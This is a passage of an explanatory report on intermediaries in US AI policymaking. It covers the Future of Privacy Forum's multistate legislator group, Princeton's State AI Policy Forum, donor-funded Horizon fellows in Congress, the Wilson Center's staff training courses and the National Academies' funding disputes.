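The two sides contradict each other most directly on Texas. The committee's press release called the Forum "a key player" in creating the bill. Polonetsky had said the Forum played no role in the bill and took no position on it. He said Capriglione had worked instead with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, and had held hearings around the state.

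Cruz made the charge in his letter only in a footnote, which listed the Texas, Virginia and Colorado measures as "developed with FPF's assistance" without citing a source. Ball relied on the resemblance between the bills and on their sponsors' seats on the steering committee. Neither produced a draft or message showing that the Forum's staff had written any of the bills' text.

However, the group did work on the bill. On January 27, 2025, while the Forum still convened it, the group took testimony on a model bill, Connecticut's version of it and the Texas bill. Bethany Abbate, speaking for the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, addressed "Chair Maroney" and the group's members. In *Testimony of Bethany Abbate* (2025), she said the Texas bill largely shared the goals of Colorado's law.

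The Colorado approach therefore probably reached Texas partly through the group, and Capriglione then developed it with advisers there. As far as anyone has shown, Polonetsky's denial is accurate about the drafting, but it is too broad if it also covers the group's discussions, because the Forum organized the group that reviewed the bill.

The letter also complained that the Forum would not name the group's ordinary members. That was largely true, though 62 people had identified themselves by signing the December letter. They would be less than a third of a group of 200.

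### Too strict and too weak

Ball and Cruz attacked the bills as too strict, while consumer and civil liberties groups found them too weak. At the January session, the Consumer Federation of America criticized the bills' broad exemptions and legal defenses and asked lawmakers to let people sue companies themselves, according to its *CFA Testifies on State AI Legislation Model to Multistate Group of Lawmakers* (2025). Abbate, commenting on the same three bills, wanted narrower definitions, more protection for trade secrets and limits on the attorney general's power to demand data.

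Consumer Reports opposed Virginia's bill unless legislators closed loopholes in the definition of high-risk AI and required developers to test for unjustified differences between groups. It backed Colorado's law but wanted it strengthened too. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Meyer that the Texas bill had become weaker between its draft and its filing. The draft covered AI that was a "contributing factor" in a decision, while the filed version covered only AI that was a "substantial factor". Scherer thought companies could avoid the bill's requirements by having an employee rubber-stamp the software's recommendations.

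The best evidence of industry influence concerns Workday, which sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. The Record obtained a confidential model bill that Workday had shared with legislators, and reported in *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* that its language closely resembled central parts of bills in six states, including Maroney's in Connecticut. One borrowed clause limited the rules to tools that were the "controlling factor" in a decision, the easiest test to avoid. Maroney said he had considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him the bill. Workday said the clause rightly separated decisions that software controls from those where an informed person stays in charge.

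A Workday executive also presented the company's proposals to the working group on March 1, 2024. But legislators had introduced all six bills in January and February, so that presentation cannot explain the shared wording. Direct contact with sponsors explains it better, at least in Connecticut. The steering committee gave Workday a valuable audience of legislators from many states, but the wording could spread without the Forum.

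Companies did not get everything they wanted. Colorado's law uses "substantial factor", the middle of the three tests, and Abbate asked for many changes to the later bills. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that Alphabet and Microsoft help to fund, opposed the Texas bill outright. Fortune (2024) reported that legislators from several states faced pressure that year from unions and consumer groups, who wanted more disclosure and a right to sue, and from companies that resisted both. IAPP's *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it* reported that Maldonado told a Virginia committee that everyone who lobbied on the 2025 bill had got some of what they wanted but not all of it.

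Both sides objected to the bill, but their objections partly agree and do not prove that it is balanced. Lonsdale argued that large companies could afford the paperwork and small competitors could not. Scherer argued that companies could use human review to avoid the rules altogether. A law could have both faults, and a large employer's software supplier would benefit from it. That is some evidence that industry influenced the sponsors, but it does not show that members captured the Forum, because no one has linked their money to a choice of speaker, topic or wording.

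Polonetsky's best defense against the claim that the Forum served the Biden administration was to stress that over 90% of its money was private. This also strengthened the other charge against the Forum, because it reminded consumer groups that the working group's convener was mostly privately funded.

### What happened to the bills

Virginia's legislature passed Maldonado's bill in February 2025. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on March 24, although Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, considered it friendlier to industry than Colorado's law. By November Maldonado planned to focus first on disclosure and transparency, citing federal threats to block state AI laws.

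In Texas, Capriglione filed a new bill on March 14. Transparency Coalition's *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0* (2025) compares the two versions. The new one dropped the category of high-risk AI, along with the duty to take reasonable care and the required impact assessments. Only government agencies would have to tell people they were dealing with AI. Private companies still could not build systems intended to encourage suicide or crime.

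Governor Greg Abbott signed the final law that June. Its ban on discrimination covers only AI developed or deployed with the intent to discriminate unlawfully (Goodwin, 2025). A hiring tool that rejects far more Black applicants than white ones would not break the ban unless someone could prove that its developer or user intended to discriminate. Capriglione told IAPP that legislators had not wanted to be "overburdensome" and had been listening to industry.

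The Forum's withdrawal probably had little to do with either outcome. By the time Cruz wrote his letter, Capriglione had replaced the Texas bill that the letter criticized and Youngkin had vetoed Virginia's. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation, attributes the Texas rewrite to lobbying by technology companies and a change of mood among Republicans after Trump took office. That change had also made the Forum's role harder to defend.

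Colorado's law survived, but in August 2025 the legislature delayed it from February to June 2026, and the governor later proposed replacing it. Maroney's bill in Connecticut failed a second time in 2025. In September 2026 Maroney and a colleague in the state House began leading an AI working group within Connecticut's own legislature, according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Connecticut's AI Working Group Holds Inaugural Meeting* (2026).

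### Princeton's State AI Policy Forum

On September 26, 2025, seven months after the Future of Privacy Forum withdrew, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy held the first meeting of the State AI Policy Forum. *The State AI Policy Forum* (Kshirsagar, 2025) described it as a neutral place where legislators could learn what AI systems do without relying on industry lobbyists or advocacy groups. The new forum aimed at knowledge "rather than outcomes". This was narrower than the purpose of the earlier group, which its leading members had used to compare and promote bills.

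The new forum copied much of the old design, including the Chatham House Rule and a steering committee of state legislators that guides the choice of topics. But its organizer is a university center, advised by a council of academics from several institutions, rather than a think tank with corporate members. Only invited legislators and their staff can attend, whereas any state legislator could join the earlier group. Restricting attendance makes it easier to keep lobbyists out but harder to show that the participants are representative.

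Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges* described the meeting as an attempt to give legislators a fresh start. It quoted a question about how to move forward "in a climate that doesn't want us to do this work."

Princeton's announcement named no outside funder, so legislators could not tell from it whether the university, a grant or a company's gift paid for the forum. A wealthy university can absorb the loss of any one donor more easily than a small nonprofit can. But Princeton also receives a great deal of federal research money, and the Trump administration suspended several dozen of the university's grants in April 2025. An official who disliked the forum could therefore threaten Princeton's funding even if the forum itself received no federal money.

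The forum was still part of Princeton's AI policy work in March 2026, according to Mercer Times' *Princeton SPIA outlines efforts to inform AI policy and educate future leaders*. Tithi Chattopadhyay, the center's executive director, hoped it would be a resource for state and local legislators as governments use more AI, which suggests the program was still at an early stage. Princeton gave no attendance figures and named no law or bill that the meetings had influenced, though a forum that avoids promoting bills would not measure its success by its influence on legislation.

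*Twelve Young Lawmakers Join Forces to Shape State AI Policy* describes how Future Caucus, a nonprofit for young legislators, also set up a task force of twelve to hold public hearings and closed briefings with experts from industry, universities and civil society. A group of twelve can study a subject in more depth than a group of 200, but it includes members from far fewer legislatures.

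## The Horizon fellows in Congress

Legislators attend a meeting such as Princeton's forum for a few hours, whereas a donor-paid fellow works in a legislator's office full-time for a year or two. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington charity that started in 2022, supplies fellows who are experts in AI and biotechnology. By 2025 it had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. In its first year, all its reported income came from organizations linked to one couple, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Critics have asked whether the fellows serve Congress or the couple's priorities.

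### How a fellow joins an office

Outside fellowships are a routine part of Congress. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) lists Horizon alongside programs for geologists, veterans and health specialists.

Horizon co-founder Remco Zwetsloot described how the fellowship works in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Horizon selects fellows and gives them about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online, in how policymaking works and how to write for policymakers. Fellows and possible hosts then interview each other, and Horizon funds a placement only if both agree to it. After that, the fellow and the host decide what the fellow works on. A fellow may spend one year at a think tank and the next in Congress, or the reverse.

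Rutgers University advertised the latest round to its students, with applications due by August 30, 2026 and jobs starting in 2027. According to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), Horizon will pay junior fellows $78,000 a year, fellows $130,000 and senior fellows at least $190,000. Each also gets $17,000 toward benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. A fellow paid $130,000 can cost $153,000 in the first year, not counting what Horizon spends on its own staff and training.

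In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000. Zwetsloot said he did not want to pay so much that he attracted people who would refuse a government salary afterwards.

The host office pays nothing for a fellow. An average House member's Washington office has a staff of about eight, so one fellow adds about an eighth to its working time and may spend all of that time on technology.

### The ethics rules

Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, attributes these arrangements to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits pay people who work temporarily in government. That explanation fits federal agencies better than Congress. The act lists a few legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress, but not the offices of senators and representatives, which follow the ethics rules of their chamber.

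Senate Rule 41 requires a supervisor to report who is paying an outside-funded worker and how much. A worker who stays more than 90 days in a year must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. Under House ethics guidance, a fellowship counts as education for the fellow, and offices should not assign duties that would benefit the sponsoring organization.

The House restriction is fairly easy to apply to a scientific society. For example, an office should not ask a fellow sponsored by a geological society to work on that society's funding. The restriction is harder to apply to Horizon, which takes no policy positions and so has little to gain from any particular bill. Its largest donors have strong views on AI policy, but the rule concerns the sponsor, not the sponsor's donors.

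### The older programs

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in Congress since 1973. Scientific societies choose and pay for most of these fellows. TechCongress, which began in 2016, places engineers, programmers and other technologists in Congress, with money from foundations and other donors.

| Program | Who pays | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
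| AAAS, congressional fellowships | Mostly scientific societies, each for its own fellow | About 30 a year |
| TechCongress | Foundations and other nonprofits, including Horizon | 16 in the class of January 2026 |
| Horizon | Foundations and donor-advised funds | 15 in the first class, across Congress, agencies and think tanks |

AAAS's arrangement is the least fragile of the three, because when a society leaves, the program loses only that society's fellow. Its drawback is that no society is responsible for making sure Congress has enough AI experts.

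TechCongress's placements resemble Horizon's. *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists eight fellows with Democratic members or committee staff and six with Republican ones. It gives no party for the fellow at the House Appropriations Committee and no office for one other fellow. Four of the 16 had worked for Meta, Google or companies that Microsoft owns, so the question of industry ties applies to TechCongress too.

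Horizon also helps fund its two older counterparts. In 2023 it gave $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS, according to Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. It also gave $543,982 to the Federation of American Scientists, which has campaigned to revive the Office of Technology Assessment.

### Where Horizon's money comes from

Moskovitz and Tuna give through a foundation, Good Ventures, largely on the advice of Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker they helped create. The grantmaker has supported work on AI risk and biosecurity for years, partly out of concern for people who will live far in the future. It set up the fellowship to bring more people into US policy work on those subjects.

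Open Philanthropy records a January 2022 grant of $2,869,940 for the fellowship's first class, which it lists as 15 people. Zwetsloot ran the program as a consultant, then moved it into the new charity. Open Philanthropy no longer runs its own fellowship, according to a note on its *Technology Policy Fellowship* page.

Horizon's tax returns, which Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* summarizes, give these figures:

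| Year | Revenue | Spending | Assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $11.9 million | $0.2 million | $11.8 million |
| 2023 | $4.4 million | $4.2 million | $11.9 million |
| 2024 | $13.1 million | $5.2 million | $20.0 million |

Horizon's 2022 revenue was $11,937,990. Grantable also lists gifts to Horizon, including $11,837,990 from Good Ventures and $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. These two gifts add up to exactly Horizon's 2022 revenue, although Good Ventures reported its gift under 2023. The Good Ventures gift was larger than Horizon's total spending in its first three years, about $9.7 million.

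It is harder to say how far Horizon depended on the couple by 2024. Its two largest gifts that year, $7.5 million through the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million through Vanguard Charitable, equaled 83% of its revenue. Both organizations run donor-advised funds, in which a donor gives money to a sponsoring charity and later recommends where it should go. Tax filings list the sponsoring charity but not the donor, so the gifts could have come from new supporters or from the original ones.

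Most of the gifts that Horizon's defenders mention are small. The Packard Foundation gave $75,000 in 2024, and the Maurice Amado Foundation gave $25,000 over two years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy also named the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, whose gift amount is not public. The fund appears to belong to the family of Joe Lonsdale, who later attacked the Future of Privacy Forum. His support would be evidence that Horizon appeals to more than people who worry about AI risk.

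Horizon takes no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs, a directory of grants. A federal official therefore can't punish it by canceling a grant, and no AI company sponsors it. The policy also leaves it dependent on wealthy individuals and their foundations.

### Politico's investigation

In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro recounts that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on three senators for help with AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who had just proposed licensing for AI. His fellow had come to Congress directly from OpenAI.

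Critics cited by *Politico* feared that the fellows would focus Congress on long-term dangers instead of rules for harms that AI was already causing. They also saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to the leading AI companies. It had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.

Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that Horizon was a separate organization and that the funder "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon gave fellows no policy positions to follow and would refuse money from a donor who wanted to influence specific policies. He added that some former employees of AI companies were quite critical of those companies.

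### Cruz's complaint about federal agencies

Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the issue in July 2024, but his complaint concerned federal agencies rather than Congress. In a letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he asked the National Science Foundation for a list of everyone working there under the 1970 act and similar programs, with their titles, offices and duties.

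The White House had announced that agencies had finished every task due within 180 days of President Biden's order on AI while hiring only 150 people into AI roles. Cruz asked in his letter who had done the work, and suggested that outside organizations might have supplied the staff. He also gave other possible explanations, such as agencies pausing other projects or adding to the duties of existing employees.

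Cruz relied on press reports as evidence of donor influence. According to one, Moskovitz was paying the salaries of fellows at the National Security Council and the departments of Defense and Commerce. According to another, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had helped place associates in the White House science office. Cruz concluded that large technology companies were shaping AI policy "from the inside". But neither man's philanthropy is a technology company, and Cruz did not identify in his letter any rule that a fellow had written or changed.

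Cruz's point about disclosure was stronger. Agencies did not have to report these assignments to the government's personnel office, so nobody had a full list of the people involved or their employers. The science foundation's budget request included money to help support 1,630 such positions, which undercuts his description of the program as free labor, at least at that agency. But the request didn't identify where the people came from.

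Cruz also accepted the premise behind the fellowships. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a charity recommendation, quotes him as saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on AI.

### Export controls and the Banks office

In 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* covered a different policy, the limits on selling advanced computer chips to China. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Many of its members regard advanced AI as a grave danger, and many support chip controls. Moskovitz has identified with the movement.

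The Examiner's best evidence came from Horizon's own profiles of its fellows. One said that a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee had worked on "supporting export controls". Another described a fellow's research on these controls at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Both fellows received offers to stay in government.

The Examiner also reported that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had hosted a Horizon fellow. During the fellowship, Banks's office and the office of Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote joint letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would make chipmakers offer their best products to American customers before selling them abroad. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill, but Congress left it out of the final law. Banks's office did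 not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said it was improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder had an interest. He described the AI industry as "inserting its staffers into Congress". Horizon replied that its fellows and donors hold a range of political views and that host organizations direct all of the fellows' work. A person close to Horizon told the Examiner that some fellows were skeptical of export controls. Other fellows have published essays opposing apocalyptic claims about AI and burdensome rules.

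### Whether the fellows changed anything

The case against Horizon rests on who funds it, which offices its fellows work in and what those offices did afterwards. Nobody has published a draft, message or witness's account showing that a Horizon donor told a fellow what to do, or identified a clause in a bill that exists because of a fellow.

The work of offices that hosted fellows is weak evidence of the fellows' influence, because offices that already care about AI are the most likely to want an AI expert. A comparison of offices with and without fellows would find more AI bills from those with fellows even if the fellows had done nothing. Banks had served on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party before he reached the Senate, so he probably did not need a fellow to interest him in China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee handles export controls, and most technology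 experts on its staff would probably have worked on them.

The same reasoning could lead to odd conclusions elsewhere. Representative Lori Trahan took a TechCongress fellow into her office in January 2026, and by June she was circulating a draft to override state AI laws. The dates alone do not show that the fellow was responsible for the draft, especially as he listed his interests as privacy, scams and competition.

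The Senate's actions after 2023 also fit the takeover story poorly. In May 2024 Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published a plan for AI policy. Its most prominent proposal was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research and development outside defense. It asked committees to consider when advanced models should face testing, but it proposed no licensing system. The plan disappointed people who wanted quick rules against bias and fraud, as *Politico*'s critics had predicted. But its emphasis on spending points more to the senators' own priorities and the wishes of industry than to fear of catastrophe.

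The defense of Horizon is also incomplete, because a donor can affect what an office has time to do even when the host controls every assignment. Hall and Deardorff's idea of a legislative subsidy describes this well. A senator who already distrusts Nvidia, for example, gains a fellow who can read a chip's specifications, so the office can send more and better letters. By paying for experts in AI and biotechnology rather than, say, farm machinery, donors help choose which of a legislator's existing concerns get the most work.

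Horizon places fellows with both parties, which reduces the risk that it favors one side. But Republicans and Democrats can both still spend more time on advanced AI because a donor thinks it is important. Whether that is a fault depends partly on how dangerous advanced AI is. In the multistate group, where no donor paid for staff to work on frontier AI risk, legislators gave it little attention.

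It is hard to tell whether the host offices would have found similar help without Horizon. The Congressional Research Service and GAO could have answered some of their questions, but those agencies serve all of Congress and do not lend each office a full-time expert. Rounds hosted a fellow with Open Philanthropy funding in 2023 and a TechCongress fellow in 2026, so at least one office used another program. TechCongress's class of 16 could help only a small share of the 535 voting members. Founders Pledge reports that less than 1% of people who earn doctorates in AI enter government, which suggests that offices would struggle to hire their own experts.

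Founders Pledge interviewed several fellows and other people in Washington who praised the program. It reported that Horizon had found a placement for every fellow, more than 50 by then, and that all who had finished the program were still in policy or public service. These figures mostly describe fellows' careers and provide very little evidence about legislation. Founders Pledge, which was recommending Horizon to donors, said it was too early to judge the program's lasting effect on careers.

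### A bill to audit temporary fellows

In 2026 Young and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, proposed new rules for fellows in the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which is mainly about research and voluntary standards for AI. Young was one of the senators whose fellows *Politico* had written about.

Section 303 defines a temporary fellow as a fellow, contractor, consultant or anyone else who works for an agency without being a federal employee. Before the fellow started AI work under the act, the fellow and the head of the agency would have to certify that the fellow would not perform an "inherently governmental function", meaning work that only officials should do, such as making binding decisions for the government. The agency would have 30 days to send the certificate to the White House budget office and the leaders of four congressional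 committees.

In a yearly audit, each agency's inspector general would also count the fellows, name the organizations that pay them, describe their work and check that everyone had followed the rules. The audits would answer much of Cruz's 2024 complaint, at least for work under the act.

The section would not apply to fellows in Congress. Young and Cantwell's colleagues could keep hosting them under the existing ethics rules, which at least require Senate supervisors to name the payer. Even the proposed audit might report that Horizon paid a fellow without identifying Horizon's own funders, and donor-advised funds would make those funders harder to identify.

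### The risk of relying on one donor

Horizon does not seem close to running out of money. If all its income had stopped at the end of 2024, its $20.0 million in assets would have covered about 46 months of spending at that year's rate. The true figure is lower, because some of the money may already be promised to fellows or reserved for particular purposes, and Horizon has since raised its pay. Still, few intermediary organizations would have years to replace their donors if they lost them all.

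Large reserves protect Horizon from a sudden loss of funding, but not from attacks on its main donor. *Politico* and Cruz both described fellows by the source of their salaries, and the Examiner put effective altruism in its headline. A legislator who reads such coverage may decline a well-qualified fellow to avoid a story about billionaires, even if the donor has never contacted Horizon about its work. An attack on Moskovitz can therefore reduce the number of offices Horizon serves while its funding stays the same.

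The same donor has also funded other groups that an office might use to check the advice it gets. Open Philanthropy was the main funder of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Zwetsloot worked before starting Horizon. Horizon has funded TechCongress, AAAS and the Federation of American Scientists. An office could ask several of these groups the same question and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. If the couple changed their priorities, several of the groups could lose money at once.

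Fellows may also consider their next job. The same philanthropy funds many of the research groups that hire AI policy specialists, so a fellow who disagrees with it might hesitate to say so in public. There is no evidence that this has happened at Horizon, and some fellows have openly criticized the movement's views. But capture can occur this way even if a donor keeps its promise not to interfere.

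Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the government needed permanent expertise of its own and that fellowships were too small to meet its needs. A fellow who stays on as a regular employee helps provide that expertise, because Congress or an agency then pays the salary and the office keeps the expert even if the donor stops funding the program. But the office must find the money in a budget that rarely has room for another specialist.

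## Two advisers dependent on federal money: the Wilson Center and the National Academies

Horizon takes no government money, but two older Washington advisers depend on it. The Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a foreign policy think tank that Congress created in 1968, got about 30% of its budget from Congress and trained congressional staff in cybersecurity and AI. The Trump administration closed most of it in spring 2025. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, private nonprofits that advise the government, get about 85% of their funding from it. They have lost federal work more gradually, and since 2025 two House committees have questioned their objectivity.

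### The Wilson Center's technology courses

The training began in January 2016 with a six-week cybersecurity course for congressional aides. FCW's *Think tank to school Hill staffers on cyber* (2016) reported that it already had a waiting list. Meg King, who ran the course, said the subject scared people who might not understand how the technology worked, and that she wanted to remove that fear. The Wilson Center's *Congressional Cybersecurity Lab* describes a weekly exercise in which groups acted out a scenario, focusing on what Congress would do.

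The center later added a course on AI, which was in its sixth series by summer 2020. Experts from companies, universities and nonprofits taught aides how machine learning works and how China was developing AI. The center ran separate free versions for Congress and for federal agencies, and planned to limit each session to 25 people.

Graduates could apply for an advanced course that dealt directly with frontier AI. The spring 2025 program listed AI development "and the frontier" as one weekly topic and AI safety and security as another. An aide who attended both sessions spent four hours with specialists on subjects that the multistate working group's letter had barely mentioned.

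More than 1,200 people, some of them from federal agencies, had taken the courses since 2016, according to the Wilson Center. Even if all had worked for Congress, they would equal only about 8% of the House and Senate staff counted in 2022 and 2023, and many would have left by then. Still, the courses enrolled mainly mid-level and senior aides, who have more say than most over what a member reads.

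The center's page on the courses lists no sponsor. Private donations and grants supplied about 70% of the center's budget, so donors may have covered much of the courses' cost.

### The order of March 14, 2025

On March 14, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to shrink seven federal bodies, including the Wilson Center. The order required them to eliminate, as far as the law allowed, every function the law did not require, and to cut the rest to the legal minimum (Federal Register, 2025).

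The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Continues the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy* says the cuts would save money, reduce waste and end programs that empower government "without achieving measurable results". It does not criticize the Wilson Center's research or courses.

On Monday, March 31, four members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, entered the Wilson Center's offices and began taking over its computer systems. The center's president, Mark Green, a former Republican congressman, resigned the next day. The New York Times' *Workers at Wilson Center Put on Leave as Trump Seeks Shutdown* (2025) cites a source who said Green would otherwise have been fired. A White House official said Green had "resigned voluntarily", according to Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk's task force shuts down DC think tank Wilson Center*. The White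 House had already dismissed the center's board members, one person briefed on the events told the *Times*.

On Thursday, April 3, about 130 employees learned that they were on paid leave and should not come back after that day, and they lost access to their work email. The third session of the advanced AI course was scheduled for the following afternoon.

The center's more than 50 fellows, mostly academics and journalists working on research projects, at first expected to be paid until their terms ended. A week later, *Inside Trump’s takedown of a prominent DC think tank* (Bravender, 2025) reported that fellows had received termination notices and that the center had canceled planned events, including one on wildlife trafficking. The center told supporters it was cutting back to its "minimum statutory functions". At the time, it was still taking applications for a summer AI course for congressional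 staff.

Supporters objected that the government was dismantling a nonpartisan institution that leaders from both parties had run. Green's predecessor, Jane Harman, was a former Democratic congresswoman. Historians argued in *A Roundtable on the Cold War International History Project* (Kramer, Nuti and colleagues, 2025) that the center's archive work was just what Congress had wanted in 1968, when it called for "the increase and diffusion of knowledge". The cuts also had defenders outside the White House. One comment quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation dismissed such think tanks as a source of "fake jobs".

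### Why the charter did not protect the training

The center's charter required only a president, two federal employees, two research fellows and office space that formed part of a memorial to Woodrow Wilson. It did not mention courses for congressional staff, which the center had added almost 50 years later on its own initiative, so the order called for eliminating them.

Congress had also given the center a broad purpose, which did not specify how many people were needed to carry it out. In April 2025 the administration interpreted the charter as requiring five posts, but by May 2026 the center was announcing a full class of research fellows under the same law. Its new president, Natasha Jacome, called a strong fellowship program the "cornerstone" of its statutory mission.

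Private donors could not keep the programs open either, because the federal government controlled all of the center's money despite supplying less than a third of it. The White House had removed the board, which might otherwise have used private gifts to run the courses without federal money, and the *Times* reported that the center would return private donations.

The case is nearly the reverse of the Office of Technology Assessment's in 1995, when Congress stopped funding the office but left the law that created it in force. At the Wilson Center, the president left the law in force but stopped almost everything else, including work that Congress had not funded.

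### A new host for the courses

The training courses survived by moving to the Meridian International Center, a Washington diplomacy nonprofit founded in 1960, which calls them the Tech Labs. Meridian marked the formal handover with a reception on October 14, 2025, about six months after the Wilson Center sent its staff home. Kellee Wicker, who had directed the Wilson Center's technology program, now runs Meridian's.

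In 2026 Meridian offered introductory and advanced AI courses, a cybersecurity course and a two-day pilot for diplomats, all free. The advanced course still covers frontier AI and its safety, and participants test models themselves. Meridian International Center's *The Meridian Tech Labs* lists 1,500 alumni, roughly 300 more than the Wilson Center reported in early 2025. At 25 people a course, adding 300 alumni would take 12 full courses in about a year and a half, so Meridian may be running larger classes or counting alumni differently.

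The move replaced one source of fragility with others. Meridian's corporate council has 99 members, according to its 2025 annual report. Teresa Carlson, a trustee who helped open the Tech Labs, is president of the General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. There is no sign that Carlson or the council has influenced the teaching. Meridian also organizes visits for the State Department, with more than 1,700 participants in 2025, so a hostile administration could hurt it too.

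The Wilson Center has partly recovered. In September 2025 it named two new fellows and announced a smaller staff and narrower focus. Bravender (2026), in *DOGE-targeted think tank restarts fellowships*, reported that it was also reviving a six-week foreign policy program for congressional staff. The first session, from March to May 2026, had 29 participants, and the center scheduled a second for September 18 to October 30. Technology is one of the center's four research subjects, but the technology courses stayed with Meridian. DOGE closed on July 4, 2026, when the order that created it expired.

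### The National Academies' dependence on contracts

Congress chartered the National Academy of Sciences in 1863, and the academies of engineering and medicine later joined it. The charter requires the Academy to study a scientific question "whenever called upon by any department of the government", with the expenses paid from public funds. Much of its income comes from contracts and grants for particular studies, and agencies can stop commissioning these without breaking the charter.

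The House letter (Office of Rep. Scott Franklin, 2026) takes the 85% figure from the Academy's 2024 accounts. At that level of dependence, if all government money stopped, the Academies would need free reserves equal to 85% of a year's income to replace it for 12 months. Their endowments may not help much, because the law requires the Academy to use gifts as the donors wished.

The first losses came in 2025, when the Trump administration canceled science grants and pushed for lower spending at the agencies that commission studies. In *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding*, Zhang (2026) used accounts released on July 31 to show that the Academy cut its spending on federally sponsored studies in 2025. The Academies also laid off staff that year. Unlike the Wilson Center, they never received an order to shrink, and the Academy's members, not the White House,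 choose its president.

### The climate study

The Academies used private money, from two of their own endowments, for the study that caused them the most trouble. On July 29, 2025, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. That finding is the legal basis for the agency's limits on vehicle emissions. Nine days later the Academies announced a fast review of the evidence. They published it on September 17 and concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence had since become stronger.

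Endowments let an adviser study a question its main customer would rather not ask, but the customer's allies can still object. Before the National Academies finished its climate review, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, said it appeared to be "a blatant partisan act to undermine the Trump Administration", according to E&E News' *Republicans probe National Academies’ ‘partisan’ climate review*.

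Three Republican leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to the Academies on April 17, 2026. Their letter, from the House Science Committee (2026), makes three main complaints:

- **Funding.** The accounts of one endowment, named after the former Academy president Ralph Cicerone and Carol Cicerone, describe its income only as private contributions. Donors who wanted to keep the 2009 finding could have paid for the review without anyone knowing.
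- **Objectivity.** The Academies let people with strong views serve on a panel if they are open to new evidence. The letter argues that this allows scientists to review the research on which they built their careers.
- **Legal status.** A 1997 law exempts the Academies from most of the rules for federal advisory committees, such as open meetings. The letter calls this a loophole that lends official authority to privately funded work.

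The letter asked 16 questions, including how many studies the Academies had started themselves over ten years and how many the government had ordered. A second letter, on April 21, concerned a different panel, which was studying the links between climate change and extreme weather.

The funding complaint identified a gap in disclosure but no donor who had influenced the review. Comer later found better evidence in an email exchange in which the Academy's president, Marcia McNutt, asked Carol Cicerone to support using the endowment. Cicerone agreed to pay for a report to the EPA "on the continuing need for CO2 reduction". At least one donor therefore had a conclusion in mind before the panel met. However, McNutt had approached Cicerone, and the exchange does not show that the panel knew what Cicerone expected.

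Comer (2026) cited other documents in a letter of August 28. Staff had said in an internal funding request that the panel would exclude people who had publicly taken strong positions that others might see as political, but Comer wrote that many members had made extensive public statements in line with the panel's findings. The Academies kept one climate scientist, Inez Fung, off the panel because of concerns about bias, then chose her to review its work. McNutt had also called the Energy Department report behind the EPA's proposal "very biased". These raise fair questions about procedure that the Academies have not fully answered.

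Other parts of Comer's case are weaker. He says the Academies decided the result in advance, and quotes a press release that called the evidence of harm "beyond scientific dispute". But his footnote dates the release to September 17, when the Academies published the finished review, so the quoted phrase describes the review's conclusion. He also treats a plan to reach Congress and the courts as a sign of bias, though advising government is the Academies' main job. The review's conclusion matched that of most climate scientists. Inside Climate News' *Fossil-Fuel Funded GOP Leaders Claim a Renowned Scientific Institution Has Potential Conflicts* noted that the Science Committee leaders had received generous campaign donations from the fossil fuel industry.

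### How the Academies replied

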